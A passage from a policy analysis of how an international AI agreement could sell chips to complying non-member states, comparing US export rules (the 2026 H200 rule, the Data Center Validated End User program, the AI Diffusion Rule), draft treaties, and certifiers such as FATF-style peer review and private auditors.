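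None of the security terms would have prevented this training run, and some would have helped to hide it, because guards and closed networks keep out foreign observers as well as thieves. A data center could also meet the safeguard terms, running only permitted models with inspectors watching, and still lose a truckload of chips on the way from the airport. Members would need both security and safeguard terms, since meeting one kind is no evidence of meeting the other.

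### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The United States has already written a list of such terms for chip sales to its main rival, China. The list is in the January 2026 rule under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some of those sales case by case.

The BIS rule's performance limits apply to each chip, not to the buyer's total. Measured by TPP, about 3.4 H200s equal one of Nvidia's B300s, which the rule excludes. A Chinese developer can therefore make up much of the difference by buying more chips and paying for more electricity. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, which should stop suppliers from designing new ones to fit just under the limits.

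For each chip product, the supply conditions cap the quantity that can go to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received. If those customers had taken 400,000 H200s, as many as 200,000 could go to China and Macau. If one operator linked them all, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half. The cap also rises as American sales grow. It protects an American lead in computing power, whereas an AI agreement would need a cap tied to what the buyer could train.

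The laboratory that tests the chips before export checks their speed, memory and connections, and it may test only a sample from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time for any reason. Because the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, chips made in Taiwan must be shipped to the United States first. Testing shows that the product matches the application, but not what the buyer does with the chips afterward.

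The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's customer-screening procedures and pass it to BIS. The buyer must keep out military users, weapons programs and companies on US blacklists. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list of remote users that the exporter submits. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security, but BIS set no standard for it to meet.

The conditions on remote access also cover the models that users train. A company that rents out the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a banned user remote access to a model trained on them. Read literally, these two conditions apply only when someone rents out computing power. A Chinese developer that used the chips solely for its own work could apparently publish its weights for anyone to download.

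The rule doesn't cap training runs or require incidents to be reported. BIS plans to check the certifications however it sees fit, but the buyer doesn't have to admit inspectors. Only the exporter and, through it, the buyer make promises. China's government accepts no obligations, so the rule could not include terms that only a government can fulfill. The rule shows that a supplier can write detailed terms for a rival, but nearly all of them concern security, and publishing them is no evidence that they work.

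### What draft agreements offer non-members

Published proposals for AI agreements cover members in much more detail than outsiders. They would restrict large chip purchases by non-members, but they differ on whether a state can earn access without joining.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer states and stop outsiders from undercutting the agreement. They would coordinate export controls on chips and could extend them to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models. Non-members could develop or use high-risk models only under conditions that the members set together. The proposal therefore allows for conditional access, but it does not list the conditions. Membership would be open to most states willing to accept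 all of the agreement's terms.

O'Keefe himself raises many of the objections to this plan. AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, to which he compares them, so denying them does more damage. Nobody knows whether members could verify compliance at a reasonable cost. The agreement would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and did not join. He also warns that a state could take shared chips and models and then abandon the agreement, a danger that applies equally to chips that are sold.

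Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" comes closest to the ozone treaty's exception. He models it on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to states that accept inspection. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had failed to show it was complying with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A refused state could comply later and ask the members to reassess it. It would also have to track its own chips. Belfield's test is compliance, but he describes the qualifying states as participants in the agency, so a state that rejected the new institutions would probably get no chips.

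Belfield answers three objections to his plan. First, states refused chips might smuggle them, find algorithms that need fewer of them or build their own industry. He replies that existing US controls already create those incentives and that smuggling has been fairly small. Second, China might see the agreement as hostile, but the agreement would offer it a way to regain access to chips, which the 2025 controls did not. Third, the agreement would unfairly divide the world into states that are allowed the technology and states that are not. Belfield expects that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent this, and he has less of an answer to this objection. Supplying complying non-members on the same terms as members would help, because the division would then depend on how states behave.

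The MIRI draft is the strictest. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, contribute to superintelligence. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. It also requires authorization to sell them ordinary advanced chips, which include most modern phone processors. The presumption could allow exceptions, but the draft sets no test for granting one, and its commentary treats the right to own chips as a reward for joining. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same chip controls and warns that states may use force against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

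The draft does make an exception for one outsider, Taiwan. Taiwan has not joined the NPT under its present status, but it allows international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by the AI agreement and accept inspections without signing. It would then be, in effect, a complying non-party. The members need Taiwan's factories, which may explain why they would offer it something they refuse to others.

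Other outside states could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor them, although Scher and colleagues say that members could ban this too. Renting has a clear advantage over selling for the members, because the training limit applies on their own territory and they can cut off a customer who breaks it. The outside state gets computing power but no control over its supply, and that control is often what a government building a national data center wants most.

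Critics of the MIRI plan object that states outside it would keep developing AI and overtake the members that had stopped. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that outsiders could not get far without chips, and that their existing chips would wear out. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-member states and offer supervised computing power to states that joined. The team concedes that outsiders' research could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, but expects this to take many years. The reply depends heavily on China being a member, since China is the state most likely to supply chips to outsiders.

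Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what members should do if they fail to deny chips to outside states. In Finke's scenario, China and the NATO states have signed, but an outside state then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. Finke argues that members should be able to withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. This proposal assumes that members can't reliably predict how much computing power outsiders will have. Conditional sales could give them some warning, because a buyer that accepted a register and a quantity cap would be showing them most of what it owned. Badly chosen terms would instead supply the chips that led members to withdraw.

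### Matching the terms to treaty duties

A state that stays outside the agreement but complies with its terms should accept roughly the same duties as members. The MIRI draft agreement is detailed enough to compare members' duties with the terms for outside states. Its articles on chips and training have no direct equivalent for two of the security terms. Inspectors under the draft check what work the chips are doing, so the customer's identity matters less to them.

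| Term | Kind | Duty of members in the MIRI draft that it would replace | January 2026 H200 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resale | Security | Article V: register, notice and approval before chips move | New license needed, with denial presumed |
| Physical and network security | Security | Article V: large clusters only in declared sites open to inspection | Exporter describes physical security; no set standard |
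| Customer screening | Security | No direct equivalent; Article VII checks the work instead | Exporter submits the buyer's procedures |
| Limits on remote access | Security | Article VII: continuous checks cover remote users' work | Military and blacklisted users barred; some others listed |
| Protection of model weights | Security | No direct equivalent; Article IV limits further training of existing models | Transfer limits where the chips are rented out |
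| Matching export controls | Security | Article VI: no unauthorized sales of chips or equipment | None |
| Quantity cap | Safeguard | Article VI: possible limits on yearly chip production | Half of US shipments of the same product |
| Limits on training | Safeguard | Article IV: approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | None beyond military and weapons bans |
| Incident reporting | Both | Article IV: report and halt forbidden training runs | None |

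## Deciding who certifies compliance

Members of an AI agreement can't sell chips on conditions unless someone decides which outside states and buyers meet them. This certifier could be the supplier's government, the members voting together, an international inspectorate, a group of states that review one another, or private auditors whom an accreditation body has approved. Other fields already use all five, usually in roughly these forms:

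| Certifier | Who appoints it | Evidence it can demand | How it decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's government | Nobody; it acts under its own law | Anything it makes a condition of the license | Officials apply national policy | The exporter, under national law; the outside state has only diplomacy |
| Members' vote | The members themselves | Whatever the applicant must file | A vote or consensus at a regular meeting | The applicant, by applying again to a later meeting |
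| International inspectorate | Member states, through a board | Whatever access the outside state has agreed to | Inspectors report and the board rules | The state, to the board or an arbitrator |
| Peer review | The participating states, which lend experts | Laws, records and a visit | Experts report and the states decide together | The state gets a hearing beforehand but rarely an appeal |
| Private auditor | An accreditation body approves it; the client usually hires it | Whatever the contract allows | It checks the client against a written standard | The client, to the auditor and then to the accreditation body |

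Members could rely on a certifier only if it can inspect sites and customer records and does not profit from approving buyers. Every state that supplies chips would also have to accept the certifier's findings, because otherwise a buyer that one state refuses could buy from another.

### A state, a company or a building

Certifying a state is the only way to confirm that its government has matching export controls and enforces them. But it shows little about any one data center, since an operator can be dishonest even in a state with good laws. It may also leave out the armed forces, which can train a forbidden model just as a company can. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national AI rules, excludes defense and national security. Governments often don't publish their rules in these areas, so a certifier, like any outsider,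 would struggle to tell a secret rule from a missing one.

A company's certificate can cover its owners, its customer screening and its past conduct at several sites. But the company can't bind its government, which might seize the chips or order it to admit a user the seller had refused. If the company changes hands, the certificate may describe its former owners.

An inspector who certifies a building can count the chips, test the locks and read the access logs, but the certificate describes the building only on the day of the visit. The operator may also have other buildings. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns that a developer could split a training run among sites that are each too small to attract an audit.

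For a large data center, members would probably want all three certificates, and even those could mislead them. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common ways certification programs fail. In one, the holder doesn't do what the certificate claims, as when a government passes an export law but never refuses a license. In the other, the program doesn't achieve its goal, as when a data center certified as secure trains a forbidden model.

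### The supplier's government

The United States currently decides for itself who may buy its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies rule on licenses, and an interagency committee reviews applications to approve data centers in advance. A supplier's government can demand almost any evidence because it can withhold the chips until the buyer complies, but it needs the host government's permission to inspect a site abroad.

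The main weakness of having the supplier's government certify compliance is conflict of interest. Chip exports bring jobs, tax revenue and influence to the supplier's country, and its officials may want an ally's help with something unrelated to AI. Private interests can add to the pressure, and critics have raised Emirati business ties as a concern in US chip sales. A government may also gain from refusing to certify a buyer that complies, if it wants its own companies to stay ahead of that buyer. Other suppliers would therefore have good reason to doubt its findings. China and the United States, for example, would be unlikely to accept each other's certificates.

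National checks are easier to defend when they apply a shared standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. As Trager and colleagues describe, the US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses foreign governments itself and can bar a country's airlines if that country falls short of ICAO standards. An American chip licensing office could similarly judge buyers by the agreement's terms instead of its own.

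### A vote of the members

A vote by the members, like those of the ozone treaty's Meeting of the Parties, produces one finding for the whole agreement. Every supplier in the agreement takes part in the vote, which makes the finding easier to accept. But delegates at a conference can't inspect a data center, so they depend on what the applicant files and on how well a secretariat or committee can assess it.

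Members that export chips profit when a buyer is certified. Other members may let an old border dispute decide their vote, or trade it for favors elsewhere. If certification requires consensus, a single member can block an applicant it dislikes. If it requires only a majority, members that make no chips could approve a buyer over the objections of those that do. The suppliers might then refuse to ship, because a finding of compliance like the ozone treaty's permits trade without requiring it.

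Trager and colleagues suggest giving powerful states more influence through weighted votes or permanent seats, since these states may otherwise refuse to take part. They add that consensus also favors the powerful in practice. A state outside the agreement has no vote under any of these rules.

### An inspectorate that certifies whole jurisdictions

An international inspectorate would employ professional staff and be funded by the members. It would not earn more by approving more buyers, though a large contributor could still press it to approve an ally. It could inspect sites and customer records directly, but an outside state would have to consent to this separately because it has not signed the treaty that gives the inspectors their powers.

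Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify governments and normally leave companies to national regulators. It would set standards with those regulators, then examine whether each state had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. In one version, a state would have to license:

- the development and deployment of models that take more than about 10^24 FLOP to train;
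- companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing;
- data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

The MIRI draft bans training above the first threshold, but the IAIO would let licensed developers exceed it. Licensed data centers would have to account for every chip they bought, protect the models they held, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. A certified government would therefore do much of the checking that a chip seller would otherwise have to do from abroad.

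Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek certification. Participating states could ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions. Certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, so a supplier could still refuse to sell to a certified state.

In a stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be eligible for a certificate. The ozone treaty similarly required complying non-parties to restrict trade with other outsiders. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. If the restrictions were already in every member's law, the effort would fall on whoever wanted to stop the punishment. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and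 that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

The plan suits non-parties that comply because participating states would act under their own trade laws and would not need a treaty to give the IAIO special powers. In principle, a government could earn the certificate through its conduct without joining anything.

Trager and colleagues leave company inspections to national regulators largely to protect secrets. International staff who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety would learn how it trained its models, and rival governments might learn it from them. This risk is smaller in most outside states, which have no frontier developers, but it would grow if an American developer rented a data center there.

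A state without expert regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues support the idea with a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his agency's work to elevator inspection. He said a notice that the building's owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible. The service would help poorer states to qualify, but the IAIO would then be certifying a government based partly on its own work. It would need to keep the staff who monitor companies well separated from the staff who certify governments.

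Trager and colleagues leave open who would run the IAIO, which could be a United Nations agency, an independent nonprofit or a partnership with companies. Its board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA's board does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues expect more conflict in the IAIO than in nuclear or aviation bodies, because the leading powers agreed on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but their interests in AI diverge.

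Later work weakens the case for relying on national regulators for chip sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes what a domestic regulator needs to know from what a treaty's verification body needs to know. A regulator can rely on records that it has the legal power to check, but a foreign government has to trust both the records and the regulator. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by sending international inspectors to the sites, but this requires states to give up much more sovereignty.

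National rules are also hard to compare, because any comparison depends on what counts as a rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* includes a resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice on AI in the courts but leaves out court rulings and most voluntary commitments by industry. An IAIO would face similar choices, and it could find a state noncompliant only because the state restrained its developers by unusual means that didn't count as rules.

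### Peer review and the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews non-member states. *The FATF*, by Japan's Ministry of Finance, lists 38 jurisdictions and two regional organizations as members. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries.

A review starts with an evaluation by experts, most of them from other governments. They rate a country on 40 recommendations, which mainly concern its laws and institutions, and on 11 outcomes that show whether the system works. The procedures for the fifth round of evaluations (FATF, 2022) require the country to prove that it complies. Assessors can ask for documents and data, which the country may redact if necessary.

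Poor results lead to a closer review. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives four thresholds, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- a rating of non-compliant or partially compliant on 20 or more recommendations;
- one of those ratings on at least three of six key recommendations;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

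A country also comes under review if it stays out of its regional body or delays publication of its results. A member or regional body can nominate a country for review over a specific risk.

A country with poor results then has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with it and requires a high-level political commitment. Before the Plenary, FATF's assembly of members, considers the case, the country can argue its position in a face-to-face meeting. Uganda's financial intelligence authority (FIA, 2025) explains that the Plenary decides by consensus whenever it grey-lists a country or removes one from the list.

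FATF publishes two lists after each Plenary. The grey list names countries that have promised to correct serious weaknesses, and the black list names those that pose the highest risk. To leave the grey list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its action plan and then pass a site visit. Côte d'Ivoire joined the list on 25 October 2024, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). FATF found in June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan, and the Plenary removed it on 30 October 2026 after a site visit. Bulgaria, which left on the same day, had made its commitment in October 2023, according to Albania's financial intelligence unit (2026).

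Banks deal normally with a country until FATF lists it, and even then they mostly add checks. Chip suppliers would have to do the opposite and refuse sales until a state passed its review. If members of an AI agreement sold chips freely until a review went badly, a state could buy them throughout its one-year grace period, and a forbidden training run might take it only a day. Under the stricter rule, a state that began with weak institutions might wait two or three years for its first chips.

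FATF's evaluations are also infrequent. Under its 2022 procedures, FATF planned two or three for each Plenary, or six to nine a year, and allowed up to 11 years between evaluations of the same country. That may be enough for banking laws, but an AI certifier would need to check data centers much more often. FATF's experts talk to officials and businesses during a visit, but they judge a national system and do not audit each bank's customers.

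Members of a peer-review body can profit from finding another country compliant. *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed people who said Japan wanted Myanmar off the list to make business there easier. Japan's finance ministry denied pushing for removal, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本财政部否认推动将缅甸移出反洗钱黑名单*, although one of the two people stood by the account. FATF's Plenary kept Myanmar on the list. Its talks are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone pushed for removal or how hard.

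FATF examines its own members, whereas the ozone Parties examined theirs less strictly than they examined outsiders. In October 2026 the Plenary adopted evaluations of the United States and Mexico, as The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports. FATF's president said at the same time that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness. Many of these governments may lack the staff to do better. The Plenary agreed to tailor its assessments to low-capacity countries while keeping its standards, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. Tailoring assessments would be harder for an AI certifier, because a poorly guarded data center is a risk whatever the reason.

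FATF's *Fourth round ratings* lists the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands as members, so most of the important states in the chip supply chain already review other countries together. Taiwan is not a member of FATF, but it belongs to the regional body for Asia and the Pacific. An AI agreement could include Taiwan through a similar arrangement.

### Private auditors

Private auditors are probably the best choice for inspecting a particular building, because they can specialize in data centers and return every few months. Trager and colleagues describe how the Forest Stewardship Council, which labels responsibly produced timber, relies on more than forty certification bodies and a single accreditation body that oversees them. An auditor can read customer records if its contract allows, but it can't search a second site that the client never mentioned or compel a customer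 to answer questions.

The party being audited usually pays the auditor, so an auditor known for failing data centers will lose business to one that passes them. Members could remove most of this conflict of interest by collecting a fixed fee from buyers, choosing the auditor themselves and replacing it every few years. Under the January 2026 BIS rule on chip sales to China, the laboratories that test the chips must have no stake in the sale, but they must also be American, so the rule is not an example of one supplier country accepting another's auditors.

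Accreditation bodies already have international agreements to recognize one another's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades states on how they govern AI, checks whether a state's accreditation body has signed one. The grades rest on public searches, so a signature shows that an agreement exists but not that anyone relies on it for AI. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body for electrical equipment, has a stronger arrangement. Trager and colleagues report that its certification bodies review one another and that countries are not allowed to repeat their tests.

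Chip suppliers might accept one another's results for counting chips or testing locks. They would be much less likely to accept one another's judgments about whether a customer is a front for a foreign army, because governments often base those judgments on intelligence that they won't show to an auditor or to each other.

### When two suppliers disagree

Certifiers can disagree about the same state even when they apply similar standards. FATF removed the United Arab Emirates from its grey list in early 2024, but the European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and in April 2024 the European Parliament refused to follow FATF in removing the Emirates. According to Agence Europe, Parliament acknowledged the country's reforms but wanted a deeper assessment because European markets were heavily exposed to it as a financial hub.

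The dispute held up all changes to the EU list until June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission updates list of high-risk EU countries*. The EU then added ten other countries, including Côte d'Ivoire, which FATF had listed more than seven months earlier. Opponents of removing the Emirates from the list argued in the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution* (2025) that the Commission should not rely solely on FATF's assessments. The Parliament let the removal go ahead in July 2025, although the campaign group Transparency International objected.

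FATF could not override the Parliament because its lists have no legal force of their own. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) makes the same point about American banks, whose duties come from US law. An AI certifier's findings would also lack legal force unless the members agreed to be bound by them.

Disagreement over whether a buyer complies is more dangerous for chips than for banking or aviation. A country that distrusts a foreign bank or airline can largely protect itself by refusing the bank's money or the airline's planes. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from an Egyptian airport after a Russia-bound plane crashed, without waiting for other countries to agree. But if a chip supplier refuses a sale and another supplier sells the buyer enough chips to train a dangerous model, the first supplier faces the same danger as if it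 had sold the chips itself, and has also lost the sale.

The rule for combining several suppliers' decisions therefore matters a great deal. Suppose four suppliers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe buyer, and that their errors are independent. If one approval is enough, the buyer's chance of getting chips is:

1 − 0.9^4 = 34%

Suppose four suppliers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe buyer, and their mistakes are independent. If one approval is enough, that buyer has a 34% chance of getting chips. If all four must approve, the chance falls to 0.1^4, or 0.01%. But if each supplier also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe buyer, requiring all four approvals leaves a safe buyer with a 34% chance of getting nothing. Real suppliers would read many of the same reports and make some of the same mistakes, so the two rules would differ less in practice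 than these figures suggest.

Existing export control groups, such as those for missile and nuclear technology, lean toward caution. Trager and colleagues explain that the groups' "no undercut" policy is meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from buying from another. The United States can already achieve something similar alone for most chips through its foreign direct product rule, but the rule gives it much less control over Chinese chips. Members therefore most need to prevent disagreement between the United States and China, and neither is likely to accept the other's certifier.

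A joint certifier could set a minimum standard that both countries accept. Members would sell only to buyers it had certified, though each could still refuse a sale. Inspectors or auditors could gather evidence at the sites, and a board that included both countries could rule on it. The right to refuse would let suppliers act on intelligence they can't share, but it would also let them refuse a competitor for commercial reasons. Members could require written reasons for a refusal and a new decision within a few months. But the reasons might have to leave out the intelligence, and then the buyer couldn't answer them.

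## Approving a data center instead of each shipment

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made foreign data centers eligible for advance approval through its Data Center Validated End User program. Exporters don't need a license for each shipment to an approved data center. BIS had similarly approved companies in China and India, mostly chipmakers or their equipment suppliers, since at least 2007.

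BIS published what a foreign buyer had to disclose and promise in return for chips under the program, so members of an AI agreement could borrow much of it. But the program has almost no track record. BIS rewrote it after three and a half months, announced four months later that it would not enforce the new version, and may never have approved a data center.

### What applicants disclosed

The program covered every destination where advanced chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed states in country group D:5. An operator in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam could apply, but one in China could not. Operators in close partner states had little reason to, because most sales to them needed no license. Either the data center or an exporter could file the request. The rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, required information on:

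- current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented the operator from naming them;
- ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments, armed forces or companies on US blacklists;
- security at each site, including network defenses, staff access and a plan for handling incidents;
- the supply chain, with a plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the data center;
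- the chips requested, the reason for needing them and the computing power that each use would take.

These are nearly all security terms. The estimate of computing power for each use comes closest to a safeguard term, because a reviewer could use it to tell that an operator planned a large training run. But the rule did not forbid such a run, so an approved operator could train its own frontier model if the conditions of its approval allowed it.

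The supply-chain plan could have been a heavy burden for an outside state. Chinese equipment can give Chinese intelligence a way into a network, so the demand had a security purpose. But it also made the buyer choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and a state might stay outside an AI agreement to avoid that choice. If China belonged to the agreement, members would need a version of this term that didn't single out one of them.

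### How the committee reviewed a request

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by the Department of Commerce, decided which buyers to approve, when to remove a buyer, and when to change the list of goods that a buyer could receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) lists the committee's members as the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with other agencies joining when appropriate.

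The committee reviewed the operator's record on US export controls, its ties to American and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent diversion and misuse. It could send officials to visit the site before deciding. It also considered how well the host state's export controls worked and whether that state followed the rules of the international export control groups, so weak national laws could count against a careful operator.

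Reviewers also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. BIS told interested companies that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments to provide these assurances, though the press release said only that approval "may include" them. In practice, an operator probably couldn't get approval if its government refused to help.

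If the committee agreed, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions. The rule gave examples of conditions, such as admitting American inspectors, barring people who worked for blacklisted companies, and limiting the computing power available to countries of concern. The committee tailored the conditions to each applicant, so it could ask more of a risky site, but an operator could not tell in advance how much security would be enough. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, publishes the number of poor ratings that brings a country under closer review.

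A refusal did little harm to the applicant. It created no new license requirement, and exporters could still seek a license for each sale.

### Duties after approval

BIS was to publish each approved data center's name and location in its regulations, so that exporters would know where they could ship without a license. Before shipping, an exporter had to get the operator's signed promise to follow the rules and allow on-site reviews. The operator could use the chips only at its own approved sites in the country named in its approval. It needed separate permission to send them abroad, and the program did not let it pass them to another company in the same country.

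By January 15 and July 15 each year, the operator had to report its inventory of chips, when they had arrived, how it was using them, and what each customer was doing with them. BIS could ask to see the records behind the report, including on site. The operator also had to promptly report any important change in its circumstances. If it broke the terms, BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of its approval. BIS used this power in the older program when it removed three Chinese facilities at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026).

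Reports at this interval can reveal missing chips or a suspicious customer, but they come too late to stop a training run. An operator that misused its chips in early January would not have to describe that work until mid-July.

If the United States later stopped requiring a license to ship a type of chip to that destination, the operator no longer had to meet the conditions on chips of that type it already owned. This makes sense for export controls, since a buyer could then get the same chips without special approval. In an AI agreement it would be a loophole, because one supplier country could free a buyer from its safeguard duties by relaxing its own export law. Members would need to write those duties into the contract of sale or into an agreement with the buyer's government.

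### Universal and national approval

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, but eased it for the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could generally buy chips for use there without a license if they certified that they would follow certain rules. The strict controls on Macau and the D:5 states did not change. All other states formed a middle group whose access depended on the quantity of chips and on security.

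BIS also divided the data center program in two. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner state could apply for universal approval, which covered sites anywhere except Macau and the D:5 states. They had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site but did not need another approval. Companies from the middle group could apply for national approval, which covered one country at a time. Universal approval relied mainly on trust in the company, whereas the 2024 program had approved particular buildings.

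Universal approval came with three limits on where a company could put its chips. BIS measured them by total processing performance (TPP) and counted everything that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- no more than 25% of its computing power outside the United States and the partner states;
- no more than 7% in any one country outside that group;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

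National approval came with a fixed cap for each company in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the cap about 12 months behind the cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Buyers without either approval shared a much smaller allowance for their whole country. The limits are easier to compare when converted into Nvidia H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832:

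| Who could buy | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, each year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All buyers under ordinary licenses in one country, to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government gave assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One company with national approval, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
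| The same company, early 2026 | 1.9 billion | 120,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

None of these caps would keep a buyer below a strict training limit. If a country linked its 50,000 H100s into one cluster, it could perform 10^24 operations in under six hours, on the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty. BIS wanted to keep other countries a generation behind the leading models, which it expected to keep improving. Members of an AI agreement would be trying to stop everyone at a fixed level, so they couldn't use a cap that grew eightfold in two years.

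The accounting was also weak because chips that a company lost, damaged or resold stopped counting toward its cap. A company that reported 5,000 missing chips could therefore buy 5,000 more. The draft treaty's stricter rule for broken chips would close part of this gap.

The Diffusion Rule went further on security than the 2024 program because it gave applicants a common list of guidelines and required them to certify that they would follow it. BIS delayed three paragraphs of the list until January 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes these as baseline security obligations for approved companies. Under the rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the same three paragraphs applied to sites outside the partner states where partner-state companies stored the most advanced controlled model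 weights, even if those sites had no approval.

The new version also covered data centers that involve several companies. One company may own the chips, another may operate them, and a third may guard the building. BIS asked the owner of the chips to apply and required any separate operator to get its own approval. Other companies might have to give written assurances. Without such a rule, an owner could promise to screen customers when only the operator knew who they were.

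### How one company could have divided its chips

Suppose an American cloud company with universal approval owned a million H100s. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. Three countries at the maximum would take 210,000, so the company would need a fourth country to use its full allowance:

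| Location | H100s | Share of company total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 50% |
| Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | 250,000 | 25% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70,000 | 7% |
| India | 70,000 | 7% |
| Poland | 70,000 | 7% |
| Israel | 40,000 | 4% |

To have 80,000 chips in the Emirates, the company would need a total of 80,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 1,143,000 chips. So to add 10,000 in the Emirates, it would first have to install about 133,000 elsewhere. Newer chips would not get around the limit, because in TPP, 70,000 H100s equal only about 20,500 of Nvidia's B300s.

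An Emirati company with national approval would instead have faced a fixed cap on the H100s it could own in its own country, rising from 40,000 in early 2025 to 320,000 by 2027. An American company would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide to be allowed 320,000 in the Emirates. The percentage limits favored the largest American companies at first, but local companies could have caught up as their caps rose.

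Percentages help keep most computing power in trusted places, but they are a poor safety limit. A company half the size would be allowed half as many chips in the Emirates, even though the risk there had not changed.

### A larger allowance for governments

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS could also raise a country's shared allowance by up to 100% if its government assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with American security interests. For most countries, the full increase meant going from about 50,000 H100s to 100,000 over three years.

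This was the closest US policy came to a general offer to outside states. Any government in the middle group could seek the larger allowance, which had a published maximum, without the United States first choosing it as a partner. But BIS promised an increase only "under certain circumstances", so a government could give the assurances and still get less than double.

The offer was also small compared with what companies could get. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) points out that a single company with national approval could receive more than six times its country's ordinary allowance. Even the doubled allowance was less than a third of one such company's cap for 2027. A government that wanted a large national data center would have done better to help a local company get approved.

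The larger allowance mattered more to universities, hospitals and smaller companies that needed more than 1,700 H100s a year but could not manage a full application. These buyers shared one national allowance, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned that the rule had started a race for it. Assurances from their government would have eased that competition without any new promises about what the buyers did with the chips.

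Even a state that gave every assurance remained in the middle group with a larger quota, whereas the ozone treaty's exception treated a complying outside state almost like a member. BIS chose the partners based on whether a government had measures to prevent diversion and whether its companies would use advanced AI to advance interests the government shared with the United States, so good export controls alone would not have made a state a partner. An AI agreement meant to reward good conduct would need to specify what an outside state must do to be treated like a member.

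### Complaints of burden and doubts about the checks

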